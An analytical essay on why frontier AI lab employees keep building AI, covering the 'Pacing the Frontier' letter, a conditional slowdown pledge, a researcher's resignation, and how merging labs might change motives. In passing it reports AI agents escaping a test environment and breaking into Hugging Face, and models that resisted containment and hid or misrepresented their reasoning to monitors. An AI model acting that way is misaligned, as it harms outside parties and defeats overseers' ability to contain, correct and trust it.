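On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

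The lab employees who signed the open letter asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development (reproduced in full in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with third-party support.

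A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 (24%) stayed anonymous. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) put the total at 1,273 on 30 July, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison put it at 1,324 a few days later.

Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed each employer on LinkedIn:

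| Employer | Signatories in the first-day copy | Trask's comparison that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 of 5,567 (9.8%) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 of 10,473 (3.3%) |
| Google | 191 | 199 of 10,219 (1.9%) |
| Meta | 62 | none |

Only 18 people on the first-day list worked anywhere else, including Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

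Trask's percentage for OpenAI is probably too low. Business Chief's figures for the company's actual and planned headcount would put the share between 4% and 8%. His percentage for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories worked in other divisions, such as cloud computing. Anthropic's share is about 10% whether one uses LinkedIn or the company's own headcount.

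These are shares of all employees, and the signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as scientists. The share among researchers could be much higher, but nobody has published it. People who did not sign may have disagreed, avoided public statements on principle or never seen the letter.

#### Reasons in the comments

Seventy signatories added public comments. None promised to stop work if others did, and none mentioned their own pay, reputation or enjoyment of the research. By a rough count, 20 blamed competition between companies or countries for the speed of development or the difficulty of slowing it. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

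Some of the commenters work on capabilities. David Clyde, who works at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, wrote that he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of the work every month and that it seemed prudent to have a way to slow down. The worry extends beyond safety teams, but a few comments are not enough to tell how widely it is shared.

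Other signatories were much less inclined to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Moore's motive seems to depend on the race, but a promise from Anthropic would not be enough to satisfy Moore, who would need an enforceable agreement with other countries.

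In thezvi's collection of statements, Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish that big training improvements were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder, though he evidently still looks for them. A colleague who posts as viemccoy also signed, but opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. viemccoy's reason was to end disease and death, so joint restraint might slow the work without removing the motive for it.

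#### What a signature costs

Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its language. Signing did not require anyone to give anything up, and Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also signed.

The anonymous signatures suggest that some people still saw a risk in signing, or valued their privacy. Speaking up used to be harder. The Hill reported on an earlier letter with 13 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of whom withheld their names. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. The hundredfold increase in signatures is a poor measure of how much opinion changed, because the earlier letter asked companies to tolerate criticism, while "Pacing the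 Frontier" asked for something the companies said they wanted.

The wording also made it easy to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of downplaying the danger, and thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to machines replacing humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but defended it as the way to win the most support. As a result, a reader can't tell how many of the 1,324 signatories fear extinction, or how many would accept a slowdown that required some sacrifice from them.

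### Promises to stop if others stop

One researcher gave a much clearer condition in a 2025 online forum discussion. This person, who worked on capabilities at Anthropic, was roughly 70% confident that a worldwide halt to AI progress for a few decades would be much better than the present course. They still considered their own work probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence, though they counted its effect on the speed of the race as a harm. They said they would probably quit if they thought large fractions of people at other laboratories felt the same way, but they did not believe any sizeable group elsewhere did.

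Their reason came from decision theory, the study of rational choice. If many people at different laboratories think alike, each can treat the choice of whether to quit as one they are all making together, so quitting removes many researchers at once. But quitting removes only one researcher, from the company this person trusted most, if researchers at rival companies will carry on regardless.

This is the clearest statement by anyone who does the work that their motive depends on the race. But it is only one statement, and it is easy to make if you believe the condition won't be met. The letter a year later showed that hundreds of people at other companies wanted a way to slow down together, but the condition was about people who would act on that feeling, and nobody has counted how many would.

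An OpenAI researcher in the same discussion held the opposite view. They felt good about speeding up capabilities because the technology would help more people, and they opposed a pause because it would withhold those benefits. They took the danger from superintelligence seriously and would support banning dangerous forms of it in advance, but they thought the odds of disaster in the next few decades were tiny. Their reasons for working on today's models did not depend on whether rivals kept going.

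A safety researcher at Google DeepMind guessed it would be hard to find even 50 lab employees who would publicly ask for everyone, including themselves, to be shut down. "Pacing the Frontier" does not refute this guess, because it asked for much less.

#### A conditional pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* is a May 2026 proposal to turn such feelings into a commitment. Each researcher would promise to stop capabilities work for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier laboratory made the same promise. They could take leave or work only on safety. Until enough people had signed, a secure website would keep their names confidential and publish the number of signatories at each laboratory without identifying the laboratory. The proposal is modelled on a recent moratorium in synthetic biology, in which researchers gave up work towards mirror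 life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

Whether the pledge takes effect depends on the laboratory with the fewest signatures. The proposal lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Suppose everyone on the first-day list of "Pacing the Frontier" had taken the pledge instead, with *N* set at 50. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have reached that number. No other company could have had more than 18 names, so the pledge would not have taken effect and all 1,134 people would have gone on working.

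The choice of *N* and of companies therefore affects what a signature would show. If the trigger were impossible to meet, signers would give up no more than they do by signing a letter, so their signatures would reveal little. A pledge that covered only the four best-represented companies could take effect, but a researcher who mainly fears xAI or DeepSeek would have good reason to refuse it, even if they sincerely wanted everyone to stop.

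The pledge also faces practical obstacles. Pledgers could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. Researchers on the H-1B, a common US work visa, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if dismissed. Researchers in China might attract the government's attention. The organisers would have to check that each person worked at a laboratory without alerting the employer, and according to the proposal there is probably no risk-free way to do this. The proposed first step is a survey of what staff would sign, which would need approval from an ethics board.

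The survey would ask frontier staff directly how their willingness to stop work depends on others, which would be valuable even if nobody ever stopped. No results appear to exist. The person who proposed it could not lead the project and was looking for someone to take it up.

Executives have also made conditional offers to slow down. In September 2026 Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two attendees who spoke to The New York Times (republished in The Irish Times). The companies also feared that agreeing with each other to pause could break competition law. That is a real difficulty, but it also means that an executive can offer to slow down without much risk of having to do so soon.

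### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, one of the named signatories in July, left Anthropic six weeks later. In the post announcing his departure on 8 September, he told other researchers to ask themselves whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions. He had spent three years making models more capable through pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes him a better example of the puzzle than the safety researchers who say similar things.

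According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that the whistleblower left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He gave up real money, since the company was about to list, though he kept shares in OpenAI. Someone who cared mainly about wealth would surely have stayed the extra two months, until November.

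Coxon told Axios that pressure to race forces companies to cut corners, though he did not accuse Anthropic of having already compromised on safety. He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead. He was questioning the assessment of rivals that the "better us than others" argument relies on. CTech reports that he also thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models.

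He left while every rival carried on, so by September the race argument was not enough to keep him. It may have been enough for the previous three years, or he may have stayed for other reasons. He told The New York Times that the change was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, and that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made him more worried.

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, but that doesn't show how many researchers agree with him. More senior people had issued similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to another Fortune article (2026). Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher and an OpenAI researcher left in the same week in February 2026, the first partly to write poetry and the second over ethical concerns. A handful of departures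 among thousands of employees mostly shows that the fear rarely leads anyone to quit publicly. People who leave quietly for the same reason would not be counted.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

According to The New York Times, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public," and another wrote that this was what they had all been saying. Six of the dozen employees the newspaper spoke to at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards, which takes more courage than signing a letter the employer has endorsed.

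Evan Hubinger backed Coxon in public and kept his job, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another safety-related team at Anthropic. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Senior staff usually know more and own more shares, which makes his claim about seniority interesting, but he gave no figures.

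Critics ask why these people still go to work if they mean what they say. One answer is that they have more influence inside the companies. That September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group intended to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that employees consider whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". The Google DeepMind researcher on the forum had given a similar answer a year earlier. He argued that someone very worried about AI should join a laboratory only if doing so would reduce the risk on balance, and that his own work there met this standard.

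Staying at a lab to influence it is easier to defend for safety researchers than for the people who train the models. A safety researcher who stays may make the next model less dangerous, but a pretraining researcher who stays for influence also makes that model arrive sooner, and could ask to transfer to safety work instead.

The video testimonies that Palisade Research published in September 2026 can illustrate how worried people explain their decision to stay. Palisade chose the speakers from its own contacts, so the videos can't show how common the worry is. Speakers who know that Palisade warns about advanced AI may also emphasise fear over ambition. Neither problem makes the testimonies false, and employees who criticise their industry on camera take a greater risk than people who sign open letters anonymously.

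The companies' leaders have not stopped either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July letter. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. About a week later, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training while they investigated their models' attacks on other companies. This shows that laboratories can pause without an agreement, at least after an embarrassing accident.

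### The dispute over unreleased models

By November the argument had moved to unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations of it for human monitors.

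Some people in the sources wanted the companies to keep frontier models for internal use, while others wanted them to stop training new ones. The difference matters for motives because a researcher who opposes only public release could go on building stronger models and keep the interesting problems, the computing power and the salary, whereas one who wants training to stop is asking for that work to end.

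Mills does not report how many people held each view, how many of the sources were employees, or whether those who wanted to stop would want their own company to stop alone. Knowing the last of these would help distinguish people who object to the work from people who object to the race between companies. Employees also told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Those employees evidently do not trust their own management to develop AI safely, which weakens "better us than others" as a reason for them to stay.

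OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so had downsides. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

### The charge of marketing

Opponents of the July letter dismissed it as a product of profit-seeking or delusion, thezvi reports. The suspicion of profit-seeking is reasonable. Warning that a product is frighteningly powerful also advertises its power, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares when their employees issued their warning. Rules that slowed every company could also protect the leading ones. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature a conflicted endorsement because he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage.

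Coxon anticipated the charge of marketing and wrote in his post that "this is not a marketing stunt". He left before his shares vested, which supports his claim better than the statement itself does. The messages among Anthropic employees are also evidence against the charge, since they were writing to one another and said that the fear was not new. An anonymous Anthropic signatory complained that outsiders still took talk of AI's capabilities for marketing, and said the debate inside companies was whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

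It also isn't obvious that such talk sells anything. The writer Cal Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time, in premarket trading, on the day Mills's article appeared. The timing may be a coincidence. But employees who hold shares now stand to lose money if their warnings frighten investors, which was much less true of the people who signed in July.

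A company can also make commercial use of a fear that its staff sincerely feel. Marketing could explain why OpenAI helped word the letter and why both companies endorsed it so quickly, but it poorly explains why employees ask their own executives to stop training.

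## Which motives would remain if rival laboratories were merged into one joint project

In their comments on the July letter, laboratory employees often blamed competition for the speed of AI development. A merger would remove that reason. Nobody has merged rival frontier laboratories, so forecasts of how their staff would react rely mostly on inference. Surveys provide some direct evidence. So does the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because its scientists were still at work when the rival they feared stopped competing.

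### What a joint project would change

In the simplest version of a joint project, every frontier researcher in the member countries would work for one employer and have no rival to beat. Governments would pay the salaries and probably restrict publication to stop outsiders from copying the work. Actual proposals differ on these points in ways that affect which motives would survive.

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways to develop AI safely that the industry had discussed. Under one, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main laboratories would merge or channel their research through one international body similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. That body would supply models to participating countries. The News International's *Sam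 Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that Altman prefers an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would leave the companies separate. In the third scenario, which he called terrible, one company becomes powerful enough to deprive all the others of chips.

In *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, 龙 reports for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that OpenAI has to decide within a year which of three "endgame" paths for AI development to support. Altman also said that the company could not give ground to competitors in the meantime. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a shared standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. This is much less ambitious than a merger. Even before OpenAI confirmed the plan, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere had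 accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel", an accusation that a full merger would strengthen.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, sets out a more concrete plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international body that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders would be the United States, four close allies and several countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. China could join, but not as a founder.

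Unlike a government laboratory, the project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to do the development, and companies and individuals could buy non-voting shares in it. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The main argument for the plan is that a developer with a monopoly would be able to slow down at dangerous moments. An international project would also make it harder for one country to control superintelligence.

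Just over a year earlier, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) had reached a different conclusion. Its best guess was that a single Western project would do more harm than good, though it stressed how uncertain this was. It accepted that one project would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but warned that it would also concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would be close to the US government. Competition can also improve safety, for example when companies examine each other's models.

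Others want public ownership within one country. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove financially unviable in the market, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). Nationalisation could end the competition between the two companies, but not their competition with foreign rivals.

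### "Better us than others" without a rival

In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, the risk is 10% if we build and 15% if a rival does. Our building then lowers the total risk only if *q*, the chance that the rival builds anyway, is above two-thirds.

A merger that included every capable laboratory would bring *q* close to zero. If *q* fell to 5%, abstaining would leave a risk of 0.75%, while building would still carry a risk of 10%. The race could no longer justify building, so AI's benefits would have to justify it. However, it is only an inference that a merger could include every capable laboratory.

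If a capable state stayed outside, the argument could apply again. The joint project might also be safer than the laboratories it replaced, because it could take more time. The next table compares a project with the same risk as those laboratories (10%) with one that has reduced its risk to 6%, and shows which choice leaves the lower total risk.

| Chance that the outside state builds anyway | Risk if the project abstains | Better choice if the project's risk is 10% | Better choice if it is 6% |
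|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75% | abstain | abstain |
| 30% | 4.5% | abstain | abstain |
| 50% | 7.5% | abstain | build |
| 90% | 13.5% | build | build |

Making the project safer therefore makes the race argument's condition easier to meet. At a risk of 6%, *q* only has to exceed 40%. The people who most trust the joint project would have the strongest reason to build AGI before an outside state did.

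However, they would have less reason to hurry. Suppose a six-month pause would cut the project's risk from 10% to 7%, but the risk would be 15% if the outside state finished first. If *p* is the chance that the pause lets that state finish first, the total risk from pausing is 15% × *p* + 7% × (1 − *p*), which is below 10% as long as *p* is under 37.5%. A laboratory with several close competitors may doubt that it could meet this condition, whereas a project with one distant competitor might meet it easily.

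It is uncertain how far ahead of China the merged project would be. Epoch AI's rough estimate put China about seven months behind the United States, so a six-month pause would use up most of the lead. Forethought pointed out in a 2024 note that pooling Western computing power could lengthen the lead. But a merger could prompt China to merge its own laboratories and try harder to steal Western models. Political leaders who had created the project to beat China might also find it difficult to slow down.

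Researchers may care less about US–China competition than politicians do. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report a 2019 survey on how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems with AI. Researchers gave the risks of US–China competition the lowest rating, 1.77 out of 3, while the American public gave them 2.52. Zhang and colleagues warn that some researchers may have considered the risks real but doubted that companies and governments could manage them. The survey is also too old to show what frontier staff think now. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, still wanted the United States to keep its lead.

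### What happened at Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main weapons laboratory, in 1944. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb that would deter Hitler from using one. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. He was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history page.

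Four decades later, in *Rotblat Account*, he asked why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany did not leave when he did. He had heard three reasons:

- The most frequent was scientific curiosity. These colleagues wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
- Others thought that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. They would work to prevent its further use once there was peace.
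- Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers.

Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social conscience. Most scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. So curiosity was the most common reason among those who felt they needed one, and he does not say what motivated the majority.

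His account is evidence that a motive that depends on a race can disappear and most people will still stay. The war with Japan gave some of his colleagues a new purpose, and their superiors had other purposes for the work. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Leaders of a joint AI project could also find a new opponent, although that is an inference from one case.

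Rotblat is a single witness, and he did not count how many colleagues held each motive. Security officials did not let him discuss his reasons for leaving after he announced his departure, so he relied on conversations from before then and from much later. Some colleagues may still have believed in the German threat during the earlier conversations, and by the later ones they knew about Hiroshima and had good reason to justify themselves.

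Rotblat's departure may not have been as simple as he made it sound. His biographer, Brown (2025), calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than his "moralistic account", but no less noble, in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*. An acquaintance writing in The New York Review of Books recalled Rotblat saying that he decided to go because of news from an intelligence mission in Europe. If only a few people heard such news, we can infer little about his colleagues from their failure to leave in December 1944. We can infer more from their decision to stay after Germany surrendered in May 1945, since by then everyone knew that the German threat was over.

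Even then, the United States was still at war, so people who stayed to help end it had a real reason. A joint AI project in peacetime would have no such emergency. Because Rotblat was forced to stay silent, his departure also could not persuade anyone else to leave. Employees who would stop only if others did would need to know what the others were doing. Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

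### Curiosity

Rotblat's account suggests that curiosity can still motivate researchers after a rival is gone. This motive might even become stronger in a joint project, because researchers who want to test large ideas need computing power, and the project would have more of it than any one laboratory has today.

The individual researcher would not necessarily get more computing power for experiments, though. Suppose that five laboratories each have two units of computing power, and each uses one for its main training run and one for experiments. A merged project would have ten units and would not need to train five similar models. If it did one run three times the usual size, it would have seven units left for experiments, compared with five before. If the run were ten times the usual size, it would have none. Forethought expects governments to help with the supply of chips and electricity,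 which could enlarge the total, but how much would reach people with unusual ideas is a guess.

A joint project could also frustrate curiosity. Currently, if one laboratory rejects a researcher's idea, the researcher can take it to another or start a company. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 independent AI laboratories founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Some of the founders probably wanted more freedom to do research, although a top job and a large stake are also attractive. If governments banned frontier training outside the project, its managers would decide which large experiments anyone could run.

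### The mission

Researchers who want AI to cure diseases would still want that if they had no rivals. The OpenAI researcher in the 2025 forum discussion, who opposed a pause because it would withhold benefits, might well be happy in a joint project with larger training runs. Someone who thinks safety is the mission might be happier still, since the work could proceed more slowly and they would have only one developer to influence.

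Some evidence suggests that AI staff care about a project's purpose. In CSET's experiment, they were much more willing to help the Pentagon with disaster relief than with battlefield technology. A project that promised to share AI's benefits with the world could therefore recruit people whom a weapons programme would put off. This inference is weaker for frontier researchers, who can already work for companies that promise much the same.

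For others, the merger could conflict with the mission. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2017 that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". A researcher who joined a laboratory to stop one group from controlling AGI might see a single project as that same danger. International control and the voting rules in Forethought's plan are meant to prevent such control, but the researcher might not trust governments to keep to those rules once the project had enormous power. This is also the main worry in Forethought's 2024 note.

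### Money

Much of the pay at the top of the field comes from companies bidding for the same few people. A single joint project would have no other frontier laboratory to outbid, so pay would probably fall even without a government limit. Researchers would still want money, and those who cared most about pay could move to finance or to companies that build products with existing models.

How much pay fell would depend on the project's design. A laboratory like CERN pays salaries and has no shares to give its staff. Forethought's Intelsat plan reserves 23% of the equity for members other than the founders, including companies and individuals, so staff might be able to buy some. The companies that won the development contracts could keep paying their employees in their own shares. An engineer at one of these companies might then earn more than today, because no competitor could take the business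 away.

Who stays would also depend on what happens to employees' existing shares, so two mergers with the same pay scale could keep very different people. If governments bought the companies at market value, many employees would be rich enough to leave at once. If governments waited until the companies failed, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, the shares would already have lost most of their value, and staff would have less reason to resist the merger. These are all inferences.

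A public project might also weaken the fear of joining a "permanent underclass", because that fear depends on a few private owners taking the gains. Forethought would set aside 10% of the equity for countries that agree not to train their own frontier models, with half divided equally among those countries and half by population. If young researchers expected their country to share the proceeds, they would have less need of a personal stake, though a small national share may not reassure someone hoping for millions.

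Hassabis evidently thinks public-spirited work needs large budgets too. When he proposed an American body to test AI models, he wrote that it would need "substantial" funding to attract world-class technical staff and provide computing power, The Straits Times reports. The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay in exchange for the freedom to publish. A joint project might ask researchers to accept lower pay without that freedom, and would have to make up for both losses with interesting work, computing power or a purpose they believed in.

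### Status

If five laboratories merged, four of their chief scientists would have to accept lower positions or leave, because the project would need only one. Competition for the remaining top posts could be fierce, because an unsuccessful candidate would have no rival laboratory to go to. Forethought's 2024 note raises the possibility that teams within a single project would race each other. It offers no evidence for this, but rumoured disputes over credit inside American laboratories make it plausible.

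A merger would end the contest for researchers who wanted their company to beat Google, but they might start competing as teams, sites or national delegations instead. Each team could also still argue "better us than others", claiming that its own design was safer and should therefore get the computing power. Managers could settle that argument by comparing the designs, which rival companies can't easily do because they keep theirs secret.

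Restricted publication would limit the credit that researchers receive from people outside the project. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 84% thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Answers did not differ significantly between academia and industry. Most researchers' views about openness would therefore allow a project to keep its models secret if it published its main ideas, but not to publish nothing. Most respondents (59%) also supported reviewing possible harms before publication, so many would probably tolerate some restriction.

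The likely effects on the five motives are easier to compare in a table:

| Motive | Likely effect of a merger | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better us than others | disappears, unless a capable state stays outside | Rotblat left when the German threat ended; a few AI researchers say they might stop if others did | that many people would act on this |
| Curiosity | persists and may grow | Rotblat heard it more often than any other reason for staying | that individual researchers would get more computing power |
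| Mission | persists among people who trust those in charge | the use of a project affected AI staff's willingness to work on it | that international control would attract more people than it put off |
| Money | attracts fewer people under public pay, but survives if staff can own shares | pay rose steeply when companies bid against each other | that many well-paid researchers would leave |
| Status | moves inside the project | fear for their careers kept some scientists at Los Alamos | that fewer top posts would make rivalry worse |

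### Who would join

Zhang and colleagues' survey provides the best evidence on whom AI researchers might agree to work for, though it had no question about a joint project. In September and October 2019, the team contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) responded. Respondents rated, from 0 to 3, how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest.

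Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, a category that would include CERN, scored above 2. Respondents also trusted international organisations such as the United Nations and the European Union more than the American public did. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or the militaries of the countries where they worked. A project like CERN would therefore start with far more goodwill than one under a defence ministry.

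Researchers may trust an institution without wanting to work for it. In CSET's survey of PhD graduates from the same period, only 31% would consider working in government. Forethought expects that some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to join a government project, and hopes that international control would persuade them. It adds that researchers from other countries may be nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States would end up dominating everyone else.

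In the same survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Each respondent answered about two of three military uses, so these percentages are probably based on about 350 people. They suggest that a joint project would lose staff, or at least face protests from them, if it turned to such weapons.

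Far fewer researchers might actually resign than the survey answers suggest. Threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and saying in a survey that you would make the threat is easier still. At Los Alamos, where the weapon was real, only one scientist left for moral reasons, although wartime made leaving harder. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and they answered before competition between laboratories drove up pay. People with millions of dollars in shares may be less willing to resign over a principle, or better able to afford it.

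The project's location would also affect who joined. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 524 respondents' answers about moving abroad. Of those who lived outside the United States, 58% saw more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years. The figures were 35% for the UK, 28% for Canada, 25% for Switzerland and 16% for France. Because a 25% chance is a low threshold, these figures measure interest more than firm plans.

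Most respondents (91%) said that professional opportunities influenced such decisions, and majorities also named lifestyle, the political climate and personal relations. If a joint project had nearly all the computing power, it would offer the field's main professional opportunity, and many researchers would presumably follow it. But visa rules would make moving difficult for some. Of the respondents living in the United States, 69% thought that visa problems for foreigners were a serious obstacle to good research there. A treaty could solve this by exempting the project's staff from the usual visa rules.

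Of the respondents who took their first degree in China, 53% saw a reasonable chance of moving there, but the country appealed much less to researchers from elsewhere. Only 21 respondents lived in China, so the survey cannot show how many researchers there would join an international project in another country. The Chinese government might also prevent them from joining.

#### How selection would change the mix

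A joint project could have a different mix of motives from today's laboratories even if nobody's motives changed. Take 100 researchers, of whom 40 care mainly about interesting work, 40 about pay and 20 about keeping AGI out of careless hands. Suppose that 80% of the first group join the project, 30% of the second and 25% of the third, who see less need to build AGI once the rivals have gone. The project then has 49 of these researchers:

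| Main motive | Before the merger | In the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting work | 40 (40%) | 32 (65%) |
| Pay | 40 (40%) | 12 (24%) |
| The race | 20 (20%) | 5 (10%) |

These invented figures illustrate a possible problem. People who build AI only because of the race are often the most worried about AI. If they left once the race ended, the remaining staff would be less worried on average and keener to continue. The project could try to keep them by giving them safety work or a say in when to pause. It would also have to make sure that security rules and bureaucracy didn't drive them away, since enthusiasts for the technology might tolerate these more easily.

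If frontier laboratories outside the project remained legal, researchers who wanted wealth, fame or their own laboratory could stay outside, and the project would attract mainly people who liked public research. That might make the project more cautious, but it would bring back the rivals that the merger was supposed to remove.

### Whether a merger would slow the work

A merger would arguably remove the main justification offered by researchers who believe that their work could kill everyone. Curiosity and pay may explain why they enjoy the job, but few people would use either to defend a 10% risk of extinction. These researchers defend it by saying that others would take a greater risk. They could not say this in a joint project without serious outside rivals, and most of AI's benefits would still be available if they waited. When employees at OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a pause today,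 executives can reply that a competitor would overtake them, but the head of a single project would need a different reason to refuse.

Those who think a merger would leave the main motives intact can argue that most people don't need a justification to continue work they like. Many AI researchers consider the risk small, and the Chinese researchers who spoke to visitors largely left questions about risk to the state. At Los Alamos, the scientists who had scruples found other reasons to stay. A joint AI project would give researchers more powerful models to study, and thousands of people would depend on it for their jobs. Forethought's plan still aims to build superintelligence eventually, and its larger training runs would bring AGI sooner in exchange for more control over the final stages.

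The second case has better evidence about whether researchers would keep working, although much of it comes from Rotblat. The first is more convincing about whether they could work more slowly, because a single project could delay a training run without losing to a competitor. Its governing board would decide on any delay, and the staff's motives would affect how hard they resisted it. A curious scientist may accept a year's delay if smaller experiments continue. An employee whose shares lose value with every postponement has a reason to object, so a project that kept equity to attract the best researchers could end up with staff who pressed it to hurry.
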